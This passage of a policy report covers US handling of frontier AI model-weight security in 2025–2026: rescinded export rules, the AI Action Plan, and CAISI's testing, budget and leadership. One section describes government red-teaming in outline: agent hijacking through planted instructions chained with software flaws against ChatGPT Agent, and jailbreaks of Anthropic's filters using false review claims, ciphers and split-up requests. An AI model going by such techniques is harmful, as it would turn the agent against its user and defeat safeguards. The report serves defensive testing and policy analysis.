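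The announcement did not repeal the regulation. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, and the bureau planned to publish a formal notice of rescission in the Federal Register, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS also promised a replacement rule but did not say when it would come or what it would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

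BIS does not appear to have published the formal notice by July 2026. The Federal Register's record for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) showed no correction that month, and no note that the rule had ended. It linked to an entry titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" in the government's agenda of planned regulations, but such an entry shows only that an agency intends to act. The record is not conclusive, because a rescission would be a separate document and might not be linked to the rule's record.

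Unless a later notice changed this, entry 4E091 remained in the regulations, but officials had orders not to enforce it. A future head of BIS could reverse those orders more easily than write a new rule, so exporters faced some legal uncertainty. In practice, developers could send covered weights to most countries without the licence or security checks that 4E091 would have required. BIS kept its older powers to require particular companies to obtain licences, and used them against Anthropic in June 2026.

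## January to July 2025: revocations, CAISI and the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration ended the reporting duty nearly four months before it abandoned the export rule. By July 2025 it had also collected public comments on AI policy, renamed the AI Safety Institute and published a plan that offered developers help protecting their models.

### The orders of January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The revocation was one line in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) (Executive Order 14148), which cancelled 78 Biden-era actions. The introduction criticised diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gave no reason for revoking the AI order.

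The Commerce Department now had no instruction to ask developers how they protected their weights. BIS had asked only once, in January 2024, and its proposal for quarterly notices was no longer backed by an executive order. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could revive the reporting duty with a new order.

Some measures against theft survived that day. Trump did not revoke Executive Order 14141, which set security terms for data centres on federal land, although he revoked an order that Biden had signed two days after it. He also left the national security memorandum of October 2024 in place for the time being. The National Security Advisor had until 6 March to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which ones to rescind. In March Trump told the House of Representatives that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared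 in 2015, also remained in effect. The emergency lets the government freeze hackers' property but places no duty on the companies they attack.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which dealt with what agencies had already done under Biden's order. The President's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the National Security Advisor had to immediately review those actions for anything that might obstruct the new policy of sustaining American "AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any such measures as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime.

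The order didn't single out any security measure for repeal, and it didn't mention weights or theft. It listed national security among the aims of the new policy, so officials could have argued for keeping a narrower reporting duty that covered only the protection of weights, but they had not created one by July. The order gave the same three advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

### What companies and think tanks asked for

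The government asked for comments on the plan in February. One purpose of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation, according to the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) set a deadline of 15 March for public comments.

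Anthropic (2025) gave laboratory security its own section. It argued that the theft of even one frontier model could badly damage the whole system of export controls, because the thief would get the product of chips that the United States had refused to sell him. It mostly asked for help from the government:

- channels, both classified and unclassified, through which developers and intelligence agencies could share information about threats, with faster security clearances for industry staff;
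- new NIST standards for the physical and cyber security of the computing clusters that train and run models;
- NIST standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while a chip is using them;
- security requirements in federal purchasing, as an incentive for companies to protect their systems better.

Only the purchasing requirements would have put pressure on developers, and a company could have avoided them by not selling to the government. Elsewhere in its comment, Anthropic supported export restrictions on "certain model weights" and a legal requirement for developers to test their models if evidence emerged that AI posed critical risks to national security. But its proposals for laboratory security did not include a general legal standard for storing weights. Anthropic also stood to benefit from these proposals because it would have received the intelligence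 and the clearances itself.

The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington innovation policy think tank, argued that even with good advice, companies might not protect themselves well enough. Leading developers were racing each other, and one that spent the time and money needed to keep out China's best state-backed hackers could fall behind. The institute called this "a clear market failure" and proposed a bargain to correct it. The government would set up "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI clusters that used at least five gigawatts of power. It would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and in return it would require companies to protect their technology.

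The institute said existing standards could serve as a starting point, including the highest level of the Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors and FedRAMP High, the cloud tier that BIS had used in the export rule. It conceded that these standards would not fully protect AI data centres against the most sophisticated attackers, so it wanted the government to help companies directly with security design, staff screening and penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in. It also called for research on hardware. Confidential computing already worked for a single rack of the latest Nvidia chips, but was not yet robust enough to protect an entire cluster.

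The institute wanted to use the Defense Production Act's lending powers, among other tools, to offer developers federal support in exchange for better security. Biden had used the act to demand information. The institute's plan would have done more to change companies' behaviour, because developers would have had to meet a standard to get the support.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body that AI companies support, also took part. Its *FMF Response* (2025), filed on 14 March, described the Forum's work as developing best practices with its member firms. Such practices can be detailed and useful, but companies have no legal obligation to follow them. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, listed OpenAI, Google and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) among the other respondents. CNAS had already urged the administration in January to work with the companies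 to develop and verify stronger security protocols.

These approaches would have had different effects on a developer whose office laptops could reach the server holding its weights. Under Anthropic's proposals, NIST would have published advice on isolating the server, and the intelligence agencies could have warned the developer about likely attackers. The developer would have had to act only if it wanted federal contracts. Under the Institute for Progress's proposal, it would have had to fix the server to get federal help with a new data centre. An industry code would have let it compare its security with its competitors' and decide for itself whether to act.

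### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him at a gala that evening calling the center "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". CAISI stayed within NIST and kept the institute's role as the industry's main contact for testing, so the change was closer to a reform than to the closure the network described.

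In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he promised. But the institute had never had the power to impose standards on developers, and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, so there was little regulation of testing for him to remove.

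Lutnick also promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick seemed to both reject standards and insist on them. The two promises would be consistent if the standards were criteria for CAISI's own tests, which would not bind companies. Lutnick did not say which standards he meant or what would happen to a company that failed to meet them.

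The department gave CAISI six tasks, and four of them were mainly about evaluation:

- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- compare the capabilities of American and rival AI systems, and track the adoption of foreign ones;
- look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
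- develop evaluation methods and run tests with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

These tests could help officials to decide which models most needed protection from theft, but not to judge whether developers were providing it.

Another task was to write guidelines for measuring and improving "the security of AI systems", and to help industry develop voluntary standards. This was the only task that might have helped developers protect their weights. But the security of an AI system can also mean its resistance to manipulated inputs or poisoned training data, and the department's list did not mention weights, theft or insiders. CAISI was free to write advice on isolating servers, but developers would not have to follow it.

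CAISI's remaining task was to represent American interests abroad and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The department also expected CAISI to work regularly with BIS, but gave it no part in decisions on export licences.

No duty on developers ended on 3 June. However, the department's list omitted the institute's continuing task under Executive Order 14141 of helping to choose security standards for AI companies on federal land. The lease framework was due by 30 June, so this was the only part of the institute's standards work that might soon have had legal force.

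### What the Action Plan offered against theft

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 23 July, 181 days after Trump ordered it. One of its three general principles was to prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology. The plan imposed no legal obligations on developers. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) described its contents as "nonbinding policy goals", and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classed it as applying mainly to the government.

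Four of its recommendations bear on the theft or testing of frontier models.

| Subject | Agencies in charge | Main verb | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from hackers and insiders | Defense Department, Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies | "Collaborate" | Leading American AI developers |
| High-security data centres | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI | "Create" technical standards | Data centres for military and intelligence use |
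| AI information-sharing centre | Department of Homeland Security, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | "Establish" | Critical infrastructure sectors |
| Frontier-model evaluation | CAISI, with agencies that have relevant expertise | "Evaluate", in partnership with developers | Frontier AI systems |

None of the four has a deadline, a budget or a penalty. This is normal for a strategy paper, since presidents usually set deadlines by executive order and Congress provides the money. But an order on data-centre permits that Trump signed the same day gave agencies ten days to identify ways of shortening environmental reviews. He could have set similar deadlines for the security work.

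The AI Action Plan's only recommendation for protecting commercial AI from theft was that agencies work with leading developers to "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations" from hackers, insiders and other threats. The wording is broad enough to cover training methods as well as weights. It leaves protection to the companies, which could decline the government's help.

The agencies could still achieve a good deal this way. The Defense Department includes the NSA, which knows more about foreign hackers than any private company does. It could tell a developer which software a hostile state was exploiting, so the developer could fix its servers before an attack. Such help is more useful to a company that already wants to improve than to one reluctant to spend the money. The White House did not specify what the agencies would provide, and its recommendation omitted the faster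 clearances Anthropic had wanted. It also gave companies no new powers to vet their staff, and Thiergart and colleagues later identified vetting as an unresolved problem at the highest security level.

**High-security data centres.** The White House expected the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI models on some of the government's most sensitive data. The data centres running those models therefore had to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. Agencies would write new technical standards with industry and adopt more classified computing systems.

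These standards would protect a copy of a model's weights inside a military data centre, but not the developer's original copy on a commercial server. A thief would probably target whichever copy was easier to steal. The standards might spread if developers used them elsewhere or if the government made them a condition of its purchasing contracts, but the White House did not propose such a condition.

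**The information-sharing centre.** Several American industries have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies and officials exchange warnings about attacks. Anthropic had suggested similar channels between AI developers and the intelligence agencies. The White House adopted the general idea but proposed a centre for "critical infrastructure sectors", such as power and water, whose operators were starting to depend on AI. The recommendation left open whether AI developers could join.

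The Department of Homeland Security would also advise companies on AI-specific threats, and federal agencies would share known AI vulnerabilities where appropriate. Most of this information would flow from the government to companies. A developer that discovered that its weights had been stolen would have no new duty to report it, so the centre could warn other developers only if the victim chose to report the theft.

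Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI would test frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", focusing on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that because American models were ahead, testing them would give early warning of the dangerous capabilities adversaries would soon have. This is a sound reason for testing, but it assumes that adversaries develop comparable models later. Anyone who stole the weights would have the same capabilities immediately.

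Some other recommendations were related to weight security. The White House wanted the intelligence agencies, CAISI and others to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, as Anthropic had suggested. It wanted to keep foreign adversaries' equipment and software out of American AI infrastructure, which could remove some routes for spies and saboteurs. It also proposed to help groups of companies sell complete packages of American AI abroad, including chips and models, if the deals met "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The plan did not describe those requirements, which might have restored some of the protections in the abandoned export rule. Its proposals for new export controls concerned chipmaking equipment and the enforcement of chip controls, and none was specifically for weights.

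### Where the plan did use compulsion

The administration was willing to impose conditions in other areas. In biosecurity, the White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers. Agencies were to create enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Institutions could have avoided the requirement by giving up federal money, but it was much stricter than an invitation to collaborate.

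The plan also called for the government to buy frontier language models only from developers that kept their systems "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Anthropic had proposed using federal purchasing to promote security. The White House could have used the same purchasing rules to require vendors to protect their weights to a stated level, without a new law and without regulating companies that did not sell to the government.

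The White House also recommended reviewing Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, and the commission's past orders and settlements, to remove any undue burden on AI innovation. This could have weakened an existing sanction, because the commission was the agency most likely to act against a company that broke its 2023 promise to protect unreleased weights. The review would not have removed the commission's power to pursue deceptive companies, but by recommending it the White House signalled that such cases against AI developers were not a priority.

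Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's comment to the government, and called for strict export controls and transparency standards as further steps. The administration had agreed to provide much of the help Anthropic wanted, including testing and better intelligence, but had not adopted the company's proposed incentives and restrictions.

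### Support for published weights

The plan mentions weights by name only where it discusses open models, whose weights are published by their developers. The White House argued that open models let startups avoid dependence on one supplier, let businesses use sensitive data without sending it to another company, and let academics run experiments that need access to a model's internals. It also saw a strategic benefit, because American open models could become standard in business and research around the world.

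To support open models, the administration planned to give startups and researchers better access to computing power. It also asked NTIA to bring companies together and encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. Under Biden, NTIA had wanted to keep the option of restricting publication, but the White House now considered the choice between an open and a closed release to be "fundamentally up to the developer".

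This is consistent with the promise to help companies prevent theft, because publishing weights is a company's own decision, unlike losing them to a spy. For a model that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, however, preventing theft protects the public only if the developer also decides against publishing it.

The Institute for Progress had tried to resolve this by dividing models according to what they could do. It wanted to secure models whose capabilities favoured attackers, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and to support open publication of the rest. The Action Plan did not make that distinction. CAISI might discover a dangerous capability during a voluntary test and warn the developer, but nothing in the plan would have prevented the developer from publishing the model.

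### The end of the security terms on federal land

On the day he published the plan, Trump also signed Executive Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It revoked Executive Order 14141, which had required companies leasing federal land to meet security standards for their model weights. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by claiming that Biden's order would have burdened data centres with "pages of DEI and climate requirements".

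Biden's order contained extensive rules on energy. The Biden White House had wanted operators to buy enough new clean power to match each data centre's electricity use hour by hour. The Trump administration could have dropped those rules and kept the security terms, which did not depend on them. Instead it dropped both, as BIS had done in May when it gave up the storage conditions for weights along with the unpopular limits on chip sales.

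The new order continued to offer federal land for data centres. It also directed the Commerce Department to start a financial support programme, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Qualifying projects included those with at least $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of additional electricity demand. The Institute for Progress had wanted the government to offer similar help in exchange for better security, but Trump's order did not require companies to protect their weights in return.

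The order did refer to security in general terms. Agencies had to identify existing financial support that could assist such projects, "consistent with the protection of national security", and leases on military bases were "subject to security and force protection considerations". The Defense Department could therefore still include security terms in a lease, whereas Biden's order had generally required them.

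### What developers had to do before and after

The revocations ended only one requirement that had ever bound frontier developers throughout the United States: the reporting duty, which set no standard of protection. Without it, the government lost a way to find out about poor security. It also lost two sets of security standards. Companies did not yet have to comply with the main conditions of one, and the government had not yet chosen its land-lease standards under the other.

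| Matter | Position on 19 January 2025 | Position after 23 July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the government how a company protects its weights | Binding duty, used for one survey in January 2024 | No federal reporting duty of this kind | Lapsed without a replacement |
| Quarterly notices about large training runs | Proposed rule | No order behind the proposal | Never in force |
| Security of weights on leased federal land | Planned lease condition, with standards still to come | Federal land available without a stated standard for weights | Revoked; new land policy has no equivalent |
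| Security of covered weights held abroad | Export rule issued, with compliance due later | Rule not enforced; replacement promised | Abandoned before companies had to comply |
| Security of weights on private land in the United States | No general standard | No general standard | Never mandatory |
| Government testing of frontier models | Voluntary agreements with the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary agreements with CAISI | Continued under a new name |
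| Government help against spies and hackers | Tasks for agencies in the October 2024 memorandum | Collaboration and information-sharing in the Action Plan; no revocation of the memorandum in these orders | New offers of help, still voluntary for developers |
| Companies' 2023 promises to protect unreleased weights | Voluntary | Not cancelled by these orders | Still voluntary |

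## What CAISI did in its first year

The Action Plan called for CAISI to help developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders, and to test frontier models. In the year after it was renamed in June 2025, CAISI mostly did the testing. It found flaws in products from OpenAI and Anthropic, compared Chinese models with American ones, and reached agreements with five developers to examine models before release. It published no assessment that year of how any developer stores its weights.

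### Flaws in OpenAI's agent and Anthropic's filters

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and software for its user. CAISI used this access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could access in a session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into.

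CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

Anthropic asked for help with its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. CAISI worked on them alongside the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the findings to both, so outsiders cannot tell which team found what. The testers tried several versions of the filters on models such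 as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found these weaknesses:

- A false claim that a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the filters entirely. Anthropic patched this.
- Ciphers and swapped characters could disguise a harmful request. Anthropic improved its detection of encoded text.
- An attacker could break harmful text into harmless-looking pieces and scatter them through a longer conversation. Anthropic adjusted its filtering.
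- One "universal" jailbreak, which worked across many kinds of request, encoded the harmful exchange so that the filters missed it. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.

The testers also built software that repeatedly refined a weak jailbreak into an effective one. Anthropic published no success rates for these attacks. OpenAI's figure of about 50% applies to a single attack, so it does not measure how secure the product was overall. Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. Still, finding these flaws took considerable skill, and the companies fixed problems that real attackers might have used.

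NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) linked this work to the Action Plan's task of protecting developers from threats such as "malicious cyber actors". The link is loose, because the flaws in ChatGPT Agent endangered its users, and OpenAI did not report that they exposed its weights. Anthropic's filters work only in its own service, so they would not hinder someone who stole the weights. CAISI recognised the same problem with published weights in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, where NIST warned that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

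### The comparisons with Chinese models

CAISI published its first comparison in September 2025, testing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a Moonshot AI model that was the most capable from China at its release. The model solved 56% of the problems on a software benchmark, while Anthropic's older Opus 4 solved 67%. By May 2026, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*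 placed about eight months behind the American frontier.

To measure that gap, CAISI estimated an ability *a* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each task, and modeled the chance of a model solving a task as 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)). It then converted ability into a score on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some that are not public. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, its model looked only about two months behind.

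The Chinese developers had published the weights of these models, so there was no theft to prevent. The comparisons don't protect American weights, but they show why those weights are worth protecting, because they help estimate what a thief in China would gain. By CAISI's measure, a Chinese developer that stole the best American weights would immediately catch up by roughly eight months.

CAISI's research on agent hijacking could help prevent one way of stealing model weights, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described it as protection for weights. In CAISI's tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent out their users' login details. If a developer's engineers used such an agent at work, an intruder might obtain the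 password to the server that holds the weights.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directions and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson described the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. Meta, which had joined the White House commitments in 2023, was not among the five companies.

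NIST disclosed the main features of the agreements:

- **Access before release.** CAISI can evaluate a model before the public gets it, test it again afterwards and do other research with the developer. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.
- **Reduced safeguards.** Developers often supply versions with their safeguards weakened or removed. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn little about whether it could have written one.
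- **Classified testing.** The agreements allow tests in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers.
- **Help from other agencies.** Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agency experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

The Biden administration set up the taskforce in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. These included the NSA and CISA, the two agencies best placed to advise a developer on protecting its network. NIST described their role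 as testing models.

The versions without safeguards are the most informative about theft, because they show roughly what a thief with the weights could do.

NIST's announcement left out the terms that would show how much influence CAISI has. NIST did not disclose how long before release a developer must provide a model, how much time CAISI has to evaluate it, or who may read the results. It described product improvements as voluntary and did not mention any duty to delay a release after a bad result. It also did not mention any terms on how developers store their weights.

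The original 2024 agreements were similar in this respect. Under them, the AI Safety Institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, as Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported. The 2026 announcement put more emphasis on national security and international competition. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, an AI policy publication. The removal does not show that the agreements had ended.

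The testing could create a risk of theft. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so testing a model on one may require putting a copy inside the government's system. That would give thieves another place to attack, and a copy without safeguards would be especially attractive to them. BIS had warned of the same risk with exports. NIST did not explain in its announcement how CAISI receives models or protects any copies it holds.

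### Testing a model and inspecting its developer

CAISI built a benchmark of hacking challenges, CTF-Archive-Diamond, to test what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of 285 challenges from it. The testers look only at a model's answers, so its score would be the same whether the developer kept the weights on a server that office laptops can reach or in an isolated vault.

To find the fault, an inspector would need a map of the network, a list of everyone who can open the weights file, and a log of who has opened it. The inspector might also try to copy a dummy file of the same size out of the building from an office laptop. BIS had planned something similar for weights held abroad under its export rule.

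| | Testing a model | Inspecting a developer's security |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | Access to the model, often with reduced safeguards | Network plans, access lists, logs and entry to its buildings |
| What the government's experts do | Set tasks for the model and attack its safeguards | Try to reach and copy the weights; check how the company vets staff |
| What they learn | What the model could do in the wrong hands | How easily it could get into the wrong hands |
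| Likely remedy | Stronger safeguards or a limited release | Isolated storage, fewer people with access, limits on outgoing data |
| CAISI's record by May 2026 | More than 40 evaluations | No announced inspections |

The work on ChatGPT Agent came closest to an inspection, since CAISI looked for ordinary software flaws as well as weaknesses in the model. People with those skills could probably also attack a developer's internal network, with the developer's permission. CAISI's founding mandate would allow this, because it covers measuring and improving "the security of AI systems". But a company would have to reveal far more than it does in a model test, and it may not want officials to have a written list of its weak points.

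Model tests can help a developer decide how much to spend on protection, though the developer still has to act on the results. The weights of a model that is very good at cyberattacks need a stronger defence than those of a model that can only write emails. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), an article in a cybersecurity publication, argued that CAISI's credibility would depend on whether its assessments changed what companies released and how, rather than on the number of models it evaluated. The figure of 40 is hard to judge by that standard because NIST did not say how many evaluations led to changes.

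### The unfinished guidance on theft

The government had drafted some advice on model theft before CAISI existed. In July 2024 the AI Safety Institute issued *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), a set of voluntary guidelines whose third objective concerned stolen models. As the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarised it, a developer that relies on keeping a model confidential to prevent misuse should develop the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, including by insiders.

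This advice was strict, since a developer who followed it would have to fix an exposed server before training a dangerous model. But the guidelines were only a draft, and companies could ignore them without penalty.

The institute released a second draft in January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts. NIST listed a new appendix on evaluating models among the main changes. The second comment period closed in March, less than three months before Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. The *United States of America* entry in Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of regulation, lists the document as in consultation and records no step after the comment period closed.

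CAISI does not appear to have finished these guidelines by mid-2026 or to have published any other guidance, audit or standard for securing weights inside a developer's facilities. It may have given advice in private. NIST claimed in September 2025 that CAISI had spent a year helping developers protect their innovations, and the two published examples may not cover all of that work. Private advice can improve the security of the developer that receives it, but other developers cannot learn from it and outsiders cannot check whether anyone followed it.

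CAISI's other projects in early 2026 were mostly about using and measuring AI, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for comments on good practice in automated benchmark tests. It also worked with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might eventually let officials test a model without receiving a copy of it.

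CAISI's partnership with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, also dealt with evaluation. It could have been a natural place to develop the security requirements for federal purchasing that Anthropic had proposed in 2025.

### Money, staff and directors

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in the 2026 financial year, according to the Institute for Progress. Congress provided up to $10 million. The rest came from a federal fund for modernising technology, which lent CAISI $10 million over two years. The institute puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would pay for about 43, with nothing left for computing power or administration.

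NIST does not appear to publish a headcount for CAISI. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding.

The Institute for Progress estimated what CAISI would need to carry out its tasks under the Action Plan. The institute consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI.

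| Budget | Amount per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Available in 2026 | About $15 million | CAISI's existing work |
| "Limited" CAISI | $26 million | Basic evaluations and baseline standards, but no capacity to "proactively protect AI IP from security threats" |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing of frontier models, more work on Chinese models and assessments of AI progress |
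| "Equipped" CAISI | $84 million | All of its tasks, including security work with industry |

The institute was campaigning for a larger CAISI, and its totals depend on its own staffing assumptions. Even so, the 2027 request nearly matches its estimate for a centre that could not actively protect developers' intellectual property. Limited funding therefore explains part of CAISI's inactivity on weights, but not all of it, since finishing guidelines that already existed in draft would have cost little compared with 40 model evaluations.

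In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he withdrew it because no one could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but he lasted four days. SecureWorld attributed his removal to White House concerns about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

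Developers give CAISI unreleased models because they trust it to handle them properly. They would need to trust it even more to let it inspect their security, and that trust is harder to build when the director keeps changing and the White House can remove a director over his links to a company that CAISI tests.

The White House also took more control over CAISI's publications. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible and work alongside the NSA, which had just received a leading role in a classified testing programme. The reported ban was either partial or brief, since CAISI later released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which had come out on 16 June, and NIST published a joint evaluation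 with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

No statute establishes CAISI, so a Commerce Secretary can reorganise it by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025. Members of Congress proposed bills to make it permanent. It was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements, evaluations and security guidelines among its duties, and gives the centre no power to inspect a developer's laboratory.

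## The dispute over a security gap

Most experts who commented on weight security in July 2025 agreed that a private company could not keep out a determined state by itself, but they disagreed about the remedy. The Trump administration offered intelligence, advice and testing, which companies could accept or refuse. Critics expected developers to spend too little on protection unless the law eventually required more. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its security promises, which gave both sides new evidence.

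### Praise from people who wanted more

AI safety groups had expected a worse plan. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that almost everyone was pleasantly surprised that week. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, saw some steps in the right direction but called the plan "at best a start". Most of the praise went to research on how models work, chip controls, testing standards and the screening of synthetic DNA, so it is weak evidence that these groups considered model weights secure.

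In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, counted the emphasis on laboratory security among the plan's best features. He agreed with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that AI companies could not yet stop China or other rivals from stealing their weights and training secrets, and he called fixing this a crucial matter of national security. He warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out, but he did not propose a mandate.

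The Institute for Security and Technology also welcomed the passages on theft. It objected that the strict standards planned for military data centres would not cover private laboratories, which needed the same protection. It saw a conflict between guarding American models and encouraging developers to publish them, because Chinese laboratories and military bodies could use whatever was published. The institute wanted a serious debate about how far openness should go, a question that would matter even if every unpublished model were perfectly secure.

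IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published reactions from its own researchers, who wanted several additions:

- Christopher Covino asked for a federal programme to share information about threats, specialised teams to test companies' defences, and faster declassification of useful intelligence. He also supported a bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, that would direct the NSA to develop a strategy for helping the industry.
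- Jenny Marron pointed out that the three executive orders accompanying the plan promoted AI development, and none of them dealt with its security measures. She doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would carry out those measures without further instructions.
- Cara Labrador wanted federal legislation that would encourage developers to put security first without stifling innovation, and guard against theft and sabotage.

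Covino's proposals would have assigned tasks to the government and let developers decline its help. Labrador's legislation might have gone further, depending on whether Congress chose rewards or penalties. These researchers broadly supported the administration's approach to security but doubted that it went far enough, so they do not clearly belong to either side of the dispute.

### Why critics expected companies to do too little

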